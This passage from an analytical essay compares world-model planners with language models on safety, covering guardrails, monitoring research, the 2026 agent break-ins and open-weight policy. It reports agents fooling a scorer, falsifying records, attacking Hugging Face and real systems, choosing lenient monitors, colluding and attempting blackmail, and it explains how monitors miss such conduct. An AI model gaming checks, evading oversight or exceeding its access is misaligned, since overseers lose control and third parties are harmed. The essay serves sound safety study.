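LeCun's own 2022 design lets some actions skip the search. Planning is slow and occupies the system's only world model, so he adds a fast mode, which he compares to human habit. A separate network learns to imitate the planner's choices and then produces actions directly from what the system perceives, a process that LeCun says "does not make use of the world model nor of the cost". A robot arm would therefore make a well-practised movement without a guardrail check. The network would have learned from plans that passed the check, so it would probably behave well in familiar conditions. But its safety would then depend on training,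 which is what LeCun objects to in language models. A builder could leave out the fast mode or run its proposals through the planner, but either change would lose some of the speed.

The configurator is another weakness. In the 2022 paper, the intrinsic cost terms are fixed but the configurator sets their weights, so it could in principle reduce a guardrail's weight to zero without altering the guardrail itself. LeCun warned that too much adjustment of the intrinsic cost could make an agent's basic drives, including the terms that implement guardrails, hard to control. He suggested confining the more flexible adjustments to the critic. He also called the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and left open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals.

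Distance from a person would also be hard for a guardrail to measure, because LeCun's world models work with abstract representations, long lists of numbers that a network has learned for itself, and no entry in the list is labelled "person". Engineers would probably have to train another network, on examples that people had labelled, to recognise a person in those numbers, and it might miss someone in a wheelchair or under a blanket. Part of the guardrail would then depend on the same sort of labelled training that the design was supposed to make unnecessary.

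A JEPA leaves out details it can't predict, and some of those may bear on safety. A toddler's next movement is as unpredictable as a leaf's, and a guardrail can't respond to something the representation omits. Engineers might be able to train the model to keep such details, but they would have to know in advance which ones matter.

Distance is among the simplest things a guardrail could measure. AMI Labs wants to work in healthcare, where harm might mean giving a patient false hope or missing a rare side effect. Nobody knows how to write a formula for such harms that works in every case.

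The critic has a similar problem with delayed harm. The arm in the example plans three movements ahead. If it leaves the cup on the edge of the table, nothing bad happens within those three movements, so the critic has to predict that someone may knock the cup off later. LeCun would train the critic on stored pairs of earlier states and later costs. Those pairs would include few examples of rare disasters, and perhaps none of the worst.

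The critic, the half of the cost that learns, is a neural network as hard to interpret as any other. Dawid and LeCun write that changes in it model the influence of "culture, norms, and other people". So much of what people call ethics would be in the critic, while the fixed half would cover things like pain and hunger. Language models also get their ethics from training, but they at least output some of their reasoning in English.

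### How a search finds the model's mistakes

LeCun acknowledges that world models won't be perfect. His 2022 paper lists seven reasons for uncertainty in their predictions, including chaotic events, sensors that miss things, representations that lack necessary information, and too little training data. Even a model with a small average error can lead to a bad choice, because the planner picks the plan that looks best, and a plan can look best because the model has underestimated its danger.

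Suppose the arm has 100 possible plans, each with a true 5% chance of taking it into the zone around the person. The engineers have set the limit at 3%, so the planner should reject them all. The world model's estimates are right on average, but each has an independent random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point. About two-thirds of the estimates therefore lie between 4% and 6%.

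The lowest of the 100 estimates will be about 2.5% on average. The chance that at least one plan slips under the limit is 90%, and the planner will then carry out a plan that looks acceptable and is really no safer than the rest. More searching makes things worse:

| Plans considered | Average estimated risk of the plan that looks safest | Its true risk | Chance that some plan passes the 3% limit |
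|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5% | 2% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 5% | 21% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 5% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 5% | almost 100% |

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The world model is equally accurate in every row, and only the amount of searching changes.

The example is deliberately harsh. Real plans differ in how dangerous they are, so searching does help find safer ones. Suppose the true risks also vary, with the same one-point standard deviation. The best-looking of 100 plans will then have an estimated risk of about 1.5% and a true risk of about 3.2%. This plan is safer than average, but only half of the apparent improvement is real, and the plan is still over the limit.

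Similar plans also tend to share their errors, so 100 slight variations on one route offer fewer chances for an error to make a bad plan look good than 100 unrelated plans. But LeCun's preferred search method repeatedly revises a plan, each time calculating and making a small change to the actions that would lower the predicted cost. If the model predicts poorly for similar plans, these changes can lead directly to a plan it misjudges.

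LeCun has proposed remedies. In 2022 he suggested choosing plans by both the average and the variance of their cost, so that the planner avoids gambles. In his 2024 slides he mentioned planning for the worst case, and he told Manyika that future AI systems should be able to predict how reliable their own predictions are. That ability would work very well in the example with equal risks. A planner that knew the standard deviation of its errors could add three points to every estimate before comparing it with the limit, and the chance of any of the 100 plans passing would fall to about 1 in 35,000.

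That calculation depends on the planner estimating its own error accurately. It might do so in a familiar kitchen, but in a situation unlike its training data, the error could be much larger than the estimate. A penalty for uncertainty would then steer the search towards plans where the model's predictions are wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low. Planning for the worst case has the same limit, since the system can prepare only for the worst case that its model can represent.

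Taking one step and looking again also helps. If a shadow causes the arm to misjudge where someone is standing, the next image may correct the error before it causes harm. This is an advantage over carrying out a long plan without checking, though many language-model agents also check the results of each step. Checking after each step does little against an error that persists from one image to the next, or an action that nobody can undo.

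### Byrnes's objection

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes critiques the 2022 paper in detail. Byrnes works on how to give brain-like AI good motives, and he shares many of LeCun's assumptions about what advanced AI will look like. He objects that LeCun never specifies the intrinsic cost, on which the whole design depends, and offers only a few brief suggestions for it, such as hunger, pain, curiosity, and pleasure in human company.

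Byrnes argues that several of these drives would work against human control. A robot that dislikes a low battery and realises that people might decline to recharge it has a reason to find a way to recharge itself without permission. Curiosity and avoiding pain create similar reasons. He thinks removing those three drives wouldn't be enough, because an AI may need curiosity to learn at all, and even a harmless goal such as designing a better solar cell is easier to reach with more resources and no risk of being switched off.

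LeCun has argued elsewhere that intelligence doesn't by itself bring a desire to dominate. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer Byrnes, whose robot has no such desire and seeks control only to keep its battery charged.

LeCun also suggested drives that would make a machine kind, such as finding people's joy pleasant and their pain unpleasant. The paper doesn't explain how to build them, so Byrnes guessed that people would label video clips by whether the humans in them were happy, in pain, or praising the robot. A network would learn to predict the labels, and engineers would then freeze it and put it in the intrinsic cost. Byrnes then imagined an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on a heroin drip so that they deliriously thank it, a scene the frozen network might rate very highly.

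He identifies two places where the system has to generalise beyond its experience. The frozen network must score scenes unlike any that people labelled, and the critic must score plans unlike any the system has tried. The AI's search makes both problems worse because it looks for whatever scores well, even by mistake. The example of the 100 plans showed the same effect with risks instead of values. Freezing the network doesn't prevent this, and it keeps any mistakes in place.

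A commenter objected that the intrinsic cost would take its input from the world model's representations instead of raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might ease the first of these difficulties, but pointed out that people would then have to label numbers they can't interpret. He also found it puzzling that the intrinsic cost is supposed to stay fixed forever, because the world model keeps learning and the meaning of its numbers may change.

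LeCun does not appear to have replied to the post. In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), a sympathetic forum member replied that the design needed modifying and suggested changes to the architecture that might meet the objections. H-JEPA is the version of LeCun's design that plans at several levels of detail.

Byrnes's critique has limits. He acknowledged that he was attacking one guess at an unspecified mechanism, and he thinks the problem probably has a solution, since humans have something like an intrinsic cost and are often kind. His fears about power-seeking concern an AI that can invent new technology and outwit people. They hardly apply to a factory arm that can move only cups, though the arm's world model could still be wrong about where a person is standing.

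In the discussion under his post, Byrnes even gave a reason to like this kind of design. The world model and the critic may each be "a big mess of a trillion uninterpretable floating-point numbers", but engineers know which is which, where each is stored, and how each is updated. That gives them ways to intervene that they don't have when a single network does everything, which is a more modest but more credible benefit than safety by design.

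### What AMI Labs has raised and what it has shipped

AMI Labs launched in January 2026 to build systems of this kind. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts its funding at $1.03 billion, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes the investment as a seed round, the first substantial funding for a new company. Anthropic raised nearly eighty times as much from its public offering, but it already had products and customers.

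The round was about twice as large as the one discussed that winter. In February, Becher (2026), in *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*, reported talks about raising $500 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion. The venture firms Cathay Innovation, Greycroft and Hiro Capital planned to invest, and LeCun advises Hiro. Becher also listed 20VC, Bpifrance, Daphni and HV Capital as potential backers. Nabla, a health technology company that AMI's chief executive, Alex LeBrun, used to run, supported his move in exchange for preferential access to AMI's future technology.

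One of LeCun's April slides gives the company's long-term goal as becoming "the main provider of intelligent systems" and lists possible applications in transport, finance and defence, among other sectors. That goal is much more ambitious than selling software for robot arms, and it is in tension with his call for a diversity of AI assistants. It also makes Byrnes's worries about very capable planners relevant to the company's plans, even if its first products are narrow.

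LeCun was making the safety argument before he had a company to promote, so it can't have come from a financial interest in the company, though that interest gives him a reason to keep making it.

So far the company has research but apparently no product. LeCun's slides include robots planning with V-JEPA 2, a model trained on a million hours of video, but that work was done at Meta before he left. According to Tech Times, preprints from his circle in late May showed that current world models remain brittle. In September, Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice president for world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and wasn't discussing product plans, as summarised in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

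AMI Labs has no record of accidents because it has no product in use yet. Language models have hundreds of millions of users and a long list of known failures, so we can learn almost nothing about which design is safer by comparing the two records. LeBrun said in early 2026 that the company would need about a year to develop its first technology usable in a product.

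## Can people see what the system is doing and hold it to limits?

Nobody can yet usefully compare the two designs' accident records, but researchers have begun to test the readable reasoning that one side relies on in language models and the guardrails that the other relies on in planners. Each design lacks the other's advantage, since a language model has no built-in limits and a JEPA doesn't reason in words.

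### What a monitor can catch

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that even a readable and honest chain of thought is useful only if the reader can spot dangerous behaviour in it. Researchers therefore test the reader as well as the text. They typically put a model in a situation where it may misbehave, give its reasoning to a second AI system acting as a monitor, and measure how well the monitor can tell what the model did.

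How well people can see what a model is doing depends on the kind of misbehaviour. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own language model, compares Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size, on tests that other researchers had published. In some tests, a model can take a shortcut by using an answer planted in the task. In others, it changes an ethical judgement to match the user's stated opinion. A strong monitor that could read both models' reasoning had trouble detecting this second behaviour in either of them. Agreeing with someone may take too little reasoning for a monitor to find much evidence of it. Longer outputs are often easier to monitor, so a developer that shortens its model's reasoning to save computing time may also make the model harder to monitor.

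The working-memory argument suggested that hard tasks would be safer in this respect, because a model has to write down reasoning that it can't do internally. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) weakens that argument. It reports that even when a model needed its chain of thought to reach an answer, the text could fail to reveal what had influenced that answer. The behaviours in the study were all benign, and the largest model had 31 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to dangerous conduct in the biggest models. The scoring was also imperfect, since a model could get full marks by naming every possible influence.

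Another approach is to have the model report its own misbehaviour. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026), who work at the company Labelbox, gave models a tool for doing this while they worked. Models used it in only about 16% of the cases that called for it, and never for severe misbehaviour, even when the researchers increased the pressure to use tools. Given several monitors to choose from, models tended to pick the one they took to be least strict. A developer would therefore be unwise to rely on self-reporting. These findings don't cover whether others can read a model's reasoning, which may still be incriminating when the model reports nothing.

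### Words the model doesn't write

In July 2026 Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, a method for reading some of what a language model leaves out of its chain of thought. The paper is called *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

At each layer of the network, the model's current state is a long list of numbers, h. Anthropic's researchers measured how small changes in h affect the final layer, for the current piece of text and for later ones, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts. The averages form a table of numbers, J. To read a state, they apply J to it, rescale the result, and then apply W, the step the model itself uses to turn its final state into a score for every word:

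word scores = W · norm(J h)

The top-scoring words are ones the model is disposed to say at some point, even if it never does. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter summary, describes asking Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" shows up in the lens, although it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. So the lens had found something the model was using to work out its answer.

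The result most relevant to safety came from a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. When the researchers suppressed the internal patterns for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", the model called the scenario a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%).

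In the other 93% Claude still declined, usually on ethical grounds, which roughly fits Leike's view that awareness of being tested explains only a small part of its good behaviour. But the ordinary test had given a rate of zero, so a developer that relied on that test would have missed a tendency that matters a great deal in a model with millions of users. The 7% isn't an estimate of what Claude would do in a real office, because a model that can no longer consider whether an email is fake may behave oddly for other reasons, as a person might.

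The lens can read only part of the network, which Anthropic's researchers put at less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and they do not claim that all misaligned thinking passes through it. In one experiment they swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish passage. When asked to name the language, Claude said French, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Well-practised skills seem to bypass the readable part, and the researchers accept that a sufficiently practised kind of misbehaviour might too. They also cannot predict which tasks will use the readable part, and they cannot make sense of some of the readings.

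Anthropic invited outside experts to comment and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues). One of them, Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reported that he had replicated the core claims on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B. He expects the lens to help suggest what to investigate, but also to miss important things and raise many false alarms. Nanda's employer competes with Anthropic, which makes his endorsement of the method more credible, but it also sells language models.

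Researchers with no such employer have since tried the lens on AI agents that collude. In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), of the London School of Economics and the Swiss technical university EPFL, used the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash to play every agent in a set of four-agent scenarios. Private instructions told two of the four to collude. Just before the colluders replied, the lens showed words related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in 86 cases out of 100, compared with 33 when the same agents had honest instructions.

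Despite that large difference, the lens would make a poor alarm. If 100 of 10,000 agents were colluding, it would flag 86 of them and about 3,270 of the 9,900 honest agents, so fewer than 3% of the flagged agents would be colluders. Flagging only words of remorse would produce a smaller share of false alarms, since those words appeared in 51 colluders and only 3 of the honest versions. About one flagged agent in seven would be a colluder, but the alarm would miss about half the colluders.

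Molinari and Bettineschi also built a detector that looks for ideas two agents share with each other but not with the rest of the group. Given one run with collusion and one without, it ranked the colluding run as more suspicious 92% of the time, averaged over four models. In scenarios that gave the agents different jobs and let the detector observe each agent only once, this fell to 52%, about the same as chance. All the colluders had explicit instructions to collude, so agents that decide to collude on their own might be harder to catch.

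### What a JEPA's numbers mean

The Jacobian lens works by translating a language model's states into the model's vocabulary. A JEPA has no vocabulary, so engineers first have to learn how its numbers relate to things such as positions and speeds.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that this relation can be very simple. LeJEPA is a recent method for training a JEPA. The true state of the world, z, is a list of independent quantities, such as the angles of a robot's joints. A camera turns z into an image, and the network turns the image into its own list of numbers, h(z). Training uses pairs of related moments, z and z′. It pushes the network's numbers for the two moments close together, and it pushes the numbers across the whole dataset to follow a bell curve in every direction. The second aim stops the network from giving every image the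 same numbers.

The proof assumes that the true quantities follow a bell curve as well, and that they drift at random:

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

Here η is fresh random noise, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the state carries over to the next moment. If a number in h is simply proportional to the true state, its values at the two moments have a correlation of ρ. A part that depends on the state in a more complicated way, through squares or cubes, has a correlation of ρ² or ρ³. With ρ at 0.9, those correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Since the training favours high correlation, any bending of the true state makes the result worse. The best possible network therefore has

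h(z) = Qz

where Q only rotates or reflects the axes. The network has recovered the whole state, but it may have mixed the quantities together, so that its first number is a blend of two joint angles.

The paper also proves that planning with h works exactly as well as planning with the true state, provided the costs stay the same when the axes rotate. Distance to a goal can meet that condition if the same network has encoded the goal. But a guardrail such as "never bend the second joint past 90 degrees" singles out one axis, and engineers would have to find that axis using labelled examples. In the ideal case they would need only about as many examples as there are quantities in the state, which would be a real advantage over a network whose numbers bear no simple relation to the world.

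The authors prove that, in the class of worlds they consider, the guarantee holds only if the true quantities follow a bell curve. To test what happens when they don't, they used a simulated arm with two joints and a network given only images of it. They measured success by R², where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than guessing the average. With joint angles that followed the random drift in the theory, R² reached 0.95. With data from an agent that was trying to reach targets, the overall score never rose above 0.5.

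When the paired images were one frame apart, the first joint's angle could still be read from the network's numbers fairly well, with an R² of 0.71, but the second joint's was lost completely. At the best spacing, eight frames, the scores were 0.80 and 0.78. Plans made with a network trained on this goal-directed data also took less direct routes. The data broke several of the theory's assumptions at once, so the experiment can't show which one caused these results.

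An agent that reaches for targets spends most of its time in a small part of the space it could explore, so the authors recommend training data that look more like a random walk. Such data are easy to collect with a simulated arm, but nobody will let a car drive at random on a motorway or a robot move at random around a hospital ward. Most video of people and machines at work also shows them pursuing goals. The ideal data will therefore be especially hard to get in the settings where a guardrail matters most.

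The theorem also covers only the present state. The model must still learn what each action will do, and a guardrail depends on that knowledge. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that accurate prediction doesn't establish safety. For example, two situations that are equivalent for the task may differ in a fact that determines whether an action is safe.

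LeCun has a stake in world models, but he and his coauthors reported the poor result with goal-directed data and explained why their theory predicts it. Overall, the evidence favours language models on visibility. The lens and the chain of thought both miss things, but researchers have used them to find misconduct in large working models, whereas the corresponding result for JEPAs comes from theory and tests on a two-joint arm.

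### Guardrails that predict consequences

For limits, the nearest thing to a test of LeCun's idea comes from researchers who have added predictive guardrails to language-model agents. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, from Zhejiang University, Ohio State University and the company Inspur Cloud, describe a system for agents that operate computers. It works like this:

1. The agent proposes one or more actions.
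2. A language model, acting as the world model, describes in words what each action would change on the screen and what it might lead to later.
3. The same model lists any written safety policies that the predicted results would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score.
4. If at least one action scores below a set limit, the agent carries out one of those.
5. If none does, the agent gets an explanation of the risk, revises its plan and tries again.

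Predicting further ahead is meant to catch actions that look harmless at first. Deleting old logs, for example, may free up space today but make a later audit impossible. Chen and colleagues report safety scores above 97.6% on two sets of tests. On one of them, agents also did up to 21.4% better at their tasks than with guardrails that judge only the present situation. The team was testing its own invention, but the result is encouraging.

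Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) at the Harbin Institute of Technology found more mixed results in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They ran four language models as agents on office-style digital tasks and simulated household tasks. In one condition the agents had no outside predictions, in another they could ask for a prediction, and in the strictest a guardrail checked proposed actions and could block them.

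| Agent | Digital safety score, no predictions | Digital safety score, enforced checks | Household tasks confirmed done safely, no predictions | Household tasks confirmed done safely, enforced checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 26.0% |

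Enforced checks raised the digital safety score for all four agents. On household tasks, the share of tasks completed and confirmed safe rose for Gemini and fell for the other three, though the falls for Qwen and GPT are small enough to be due to chance. With the checks, the models also had to process about six times as much text on digital tasks and three times as much on household tasks. Optional predictions helped little, and GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for one on a household task.

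To find the reason, Zhao and colleagues tested seven models as predictors. The models often had good overall accuracy but missed many of the risky actions. This can easily happen when risk is rare. If 5 actions in 100 are dangerous, a predictor that calls everything safe is 95% accurate but misses all five. Several models were also much worse at spotting risks more than one step ahead.

Oddly, Qwen's digital safety score rose when the researchers tampered with the predictions it was given. Replacing their content with irrelevant text raised the score from 85.1 to 88.6. Reversing the predictions raised it to 90.1, but the task-completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7, and an agent that gets hardly anything done has few chances to break rules. The researchers also ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and gave Qwen the true result. Its safety score was 84.7, no better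 than with ordinary predictions. So at least part of the guardrail's benefit came from interrupting the agent, whether or not the warning was right.

A guardrail also has to withstand deliberate attacks. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers can cause errors in text-based world models in up to 95% of cases for some types of input, and argues that some of these errors are unavoidable in any approximate model.

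These experiments don't test JEPA, because their world models are language models that predict in words rather than in abstract representations. In SafePred and the Harbin experiments, a language model also proposes the actions, and it can misread or ignore the advice it gets. LeCun's planner chooses its action by comparing predicted costs, so no separate agent has to interpret the predictions. The finding that true predictions didn't help Qwen is therefore weak evidence about his design. It may even count in the design's favour, since he would remove the step that seems to have failed.

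The other difficulties could also apply to a JEPA. It might predict ordinary events well but rare dangers badly, and become less accurate the further ahead it predicts. Any guardrail strict enough to stop most harm may also stop a lot of useful work. Researchers could look for these problems in a JEPA planner now, using simulated household tasks like the Harbin team's.

### The break-ins of 2026

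In 2026, language models also got past their limits outside the experiments designed to test them. The largest known case began on 8 July, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 made contact through a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. From 11 July, about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

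METR evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They read raw chains of thought from about 1,300 runs, relying heavily on AI systems they described as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

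The case partly supports the makers of language models. Agents had written that the attack was outside their assigned task and why they were joining it anyway, so outsiders could work out their motives in a few weeks. It is hard to imagine doing the same with a JEPA's numbers today. But readable reasoning didn't stop the attack while it was happening. The agents had also worked on falsifying their own records because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

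Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company judged their behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

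In July, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a UK AI Security Institute test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. Yet when asked separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful. This shows that a model can understand a value without acting on it. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

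LeCun explains such incidents by saying that sandboxes leaked and the agents were doing what they had been asked to do. He is right that a sound sandbox would have protected Hugging Face, but the rest of his explanation fits the evidence less well. OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task, and the replay suggests that Claude's attack didn't depend on a mistaken belief that nobody real would be affected. Anthropic had a commercial reason to blame everything on the configuration error, but it still called its models' conduct misaligned.

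By blaming the sandbox for the break-ins, he also gives up some of the best evidence for his case against language models. He could reconcile the two by saying that language models need good sandboxes because nothing in their design limits them. But then the break-ins would be partly a result of that design, and safety would depend on every sandbox holding as the models inside become more capable.

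A planner might well have needed the same sandbox. If its objective were to get the highest score and its guardrails didn't cover other companies' computers, attacking Hugging Face could have been the plan that best met that objective.

### Capability and exposure

Language models have a record of misconduct partly because they are capable and widely used, while world-model planners have hardly been tried, so the break-ins can't show that language models are the less safe design. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, but those companies' agents can write software, use the internet and work for days.

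A short clean record is weak evidence that a planner is safe. A planner that causes serious harm in an average of one in every 10,000 tasks would still have a 90% chance of getting through its first 1,000 without incident. A perfectly safe planner would be certain to do so, so a clean record is only about 1.1 times as likely with the safe planner as with the flawed one. After 30,000 tasks, the flawed planner would have only a 5% chance of a clean record, and the ratio would be about 20. These figures apply only if serious harm was possible in every task counted.

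Researchers have built tools to monitor language models and inspect their internal workings because those models are in use and have misbehaved. Nobody has put comparable effort into inspecting a JEPA, so language models' lead in visibility may partly reflect how long people have been studying them.

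## The cases for open weights and for closed deployment

Whoever holds the weights can retrain a language model or delete a planner's guardrails, so safety depends a lot on who that is, whichever design is safer. People who favour open weights want to spread them widely because they don't trust any company or government to hold them alone. People who favour closed deployment want the developer to keep them so that it can step in when a user abuses the model.

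### Power that checks power

Zuckerberg makes the broadest case for openness in his essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026 and published by Meta. He doesn't believe developers can align a single superintelligence with everyone's values, because those values conflict. He would rather spread powerful AI so widely that people, companies and governments keep one another in check. On this view, the most dangerous thing a lab can do is train a very powerful model and keep it for itself, even if its reasons sound responsible.

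Zuckerberg asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person could win cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had such a lawyer, he argues, the courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford much better representation.

The example is persuasive partly because it is set in a courtroom, where both sides need the same skill, a judge decides between them, and the loser can often appeal. Even there, equal access to a superintelligent lawyer might not give both sides equal power. If the lawyer argues better with more computing time, a landlord could still outspend a tenant in Meta's planned auction of computing power.

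The example also supports wide access more than it supports open weights, since a company could provide everyone with the same lawyer through a closed service. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that on the day of the essay, Meta released a small open model that runs on a personal computer and promised developers access to a more powerful one. Meta would have great power over billions of people if they came to depend on agents in its data centres. Open weights would reduce that power, because people could run copies that Meta couldn't alter or switch off.

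Zuckerberg applies the same reasoning to the danger from AI itself. He wants many agents, with different owners and from several labs, to compete and check one another. The break-in at Hugging Face, where about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the same attack, is some reason to doubt that they would. But because those agents all came from one company, it is little evidence about whether agents from rival labs would restrain each other.

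Zuckerberg himself raises a more serious problem. An AI that improves itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity. If it ran on 2% of the world's computing power, it would then produce about twice as much intelligence as the other 98% combined. He answers that several labs might reach this point at around the same time, and that companies should devote most of their computing power to goals that people set. Both parts of this answer depend on what his competitors do. Publishing the improved system would restore some balance, but only if the lab that got there first chose to publish it.

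### From the courtroom to computers and viruses

Zuckerberg's next example is computer security. He argues that one person with superhuman hacking skill could break into almost anything, but if everyone had that skill, people would find and repair the weaknesses in every system. He adds that defenders will have more computing power than criminals, so they will get more out of the same model. The NVIDIA letter makes a narrower claim, that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use.

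Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws. Defenders with plenty of computing power find and fix 95 of them, while an attacker finds 10 at random from the original 100. The attacker still has a 42% chance of finding at least one of the five flaws the defenders missed. That estimate is probably too high, because some flaws are easier to find than others and people using similar models will tend to find the same ones. This overlap is a good reason to give defenders models as capable as the attackers'.

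But defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. If they have found 95 and fixed only 13, the attacker almost certainly has one that still works.

This is roughly what happened in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic let selected organisations search for flaws with an unreleased model called Claude Mythos Preview. According to the 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had reported 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain open-source software, and they had patched 75, or 14%. Anthropic had yet to report another 827. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. The count came early in the usual 90-day period for repairs and probably missed some patches, but Anthropic accepted that there were too few people to do the work.

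Businesses fixing their own code did much better, using a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. So extra computing power helps most when the defender is free to change the code and has staff to do it, unlike a small hospital running software it bought ten years ago.

Zuckerberg expects AI to make most of the world's code verifiably secure in the long run, and Anthropic also expects software to become safer. But three security organisations concluded in a joint report, quoted by CyberScoop, that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. The long-run and near-term predictions could both come true, in which case the dispute is about how to get through the years before software becomes safer.

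Biology is a harder case for Zuckerberg's argument because defense can take far longer than it does in court, where a good lawyer can answer another within the hour. If somebody released a virus whose cases doubled every five days, one case would become about a million in 100 days. Even if an AI designed a vaccine on the first day, it would still have to be tested, manufactured and given to billions of people. Amodei makes this argument in his post for Anthropic. He worries that capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

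Zuckerberg asks for "humility" about biology because there are few precedents. People have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because there is less money in it than in hacking. He recommends controlling physical materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and speeding up the approval of new treatments.

The historical record is reassuring if people were held back mainly by a lack of motive, but less so if they mainly lacked skill, which a capable model would supply. Controls on materials would achieve little if Amodei is right that the materials are easy to get.

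Zuckerberg says society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. That is sensible for a hosted model, which its owner can quickly restrict, but it doesn't work for open weights, because everyone who downloaded the model, including the people who caused the first disaster, would still have a copy. His case for waiting to see what happens is therefore a better argument for wide access through a closed service than for open release.

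### Many eyes, and copies that nobody can fix

Another argument for openness comes from open-source software. Anyone can read the code, so many people look for flaws and everyone benefits from the repairs. The letter's signatories expect AI models to become safer in the same way.

Flaws in open-source code can go unnoticed even when many people can inspect it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an open-source operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Still, the maintainers fixed both flaws once they knew about them.

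Fixes are harder to spread for open AI models than for server software. The owner of a vulnerable server wants to install the repair, but a person with a flawed copy of an open model may be a criminal who wants to exploit the flaw. Suppose a researcher discovers that a certain phrase makes an open model explain how to attack a power station. The developer can publish a better version, but the criminal will keep the old one.

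Open weights are more clearly useful for research. The Jacobian lens needs access to a model's internal numbers, so outsiders could try it on Qwen and DeepSeek but not on Claude. The signatories also point out that a closed model can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Publishing a model therefore helps people find its flaws, although those flaws become harder to fix in copies that have already been downloaded.

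Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separate modules, which he thinks might reduce this disadvantage by making open models safer.

### What a developer can do with a closed model

A developer that keeps the weights can back up the model's refusals with monitoring and bans, and can fix a weakness for all users at once. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) calls combining these layers "defense in depth" and concedes that no single layer is perfect. The company expects people to eventually find ways around all its refusals. It aims to keep these workarounds narrow or hard to develop, and to catch the people who use them.

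Each layer of protection in a closed deployment makes the others more effective. Suppose a filter stops 99 out of 100 attempts to get dangerous help. An attacker who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer notices and bans the attacker after 10 attempts, the chance falls to about 10%. If the attacker then opens nine more accounts, it goes back up to 63%, so the developer also needs to know who its customers are. Someone with open weights can make unlimited attempts in private, or train the model to stop refusing.

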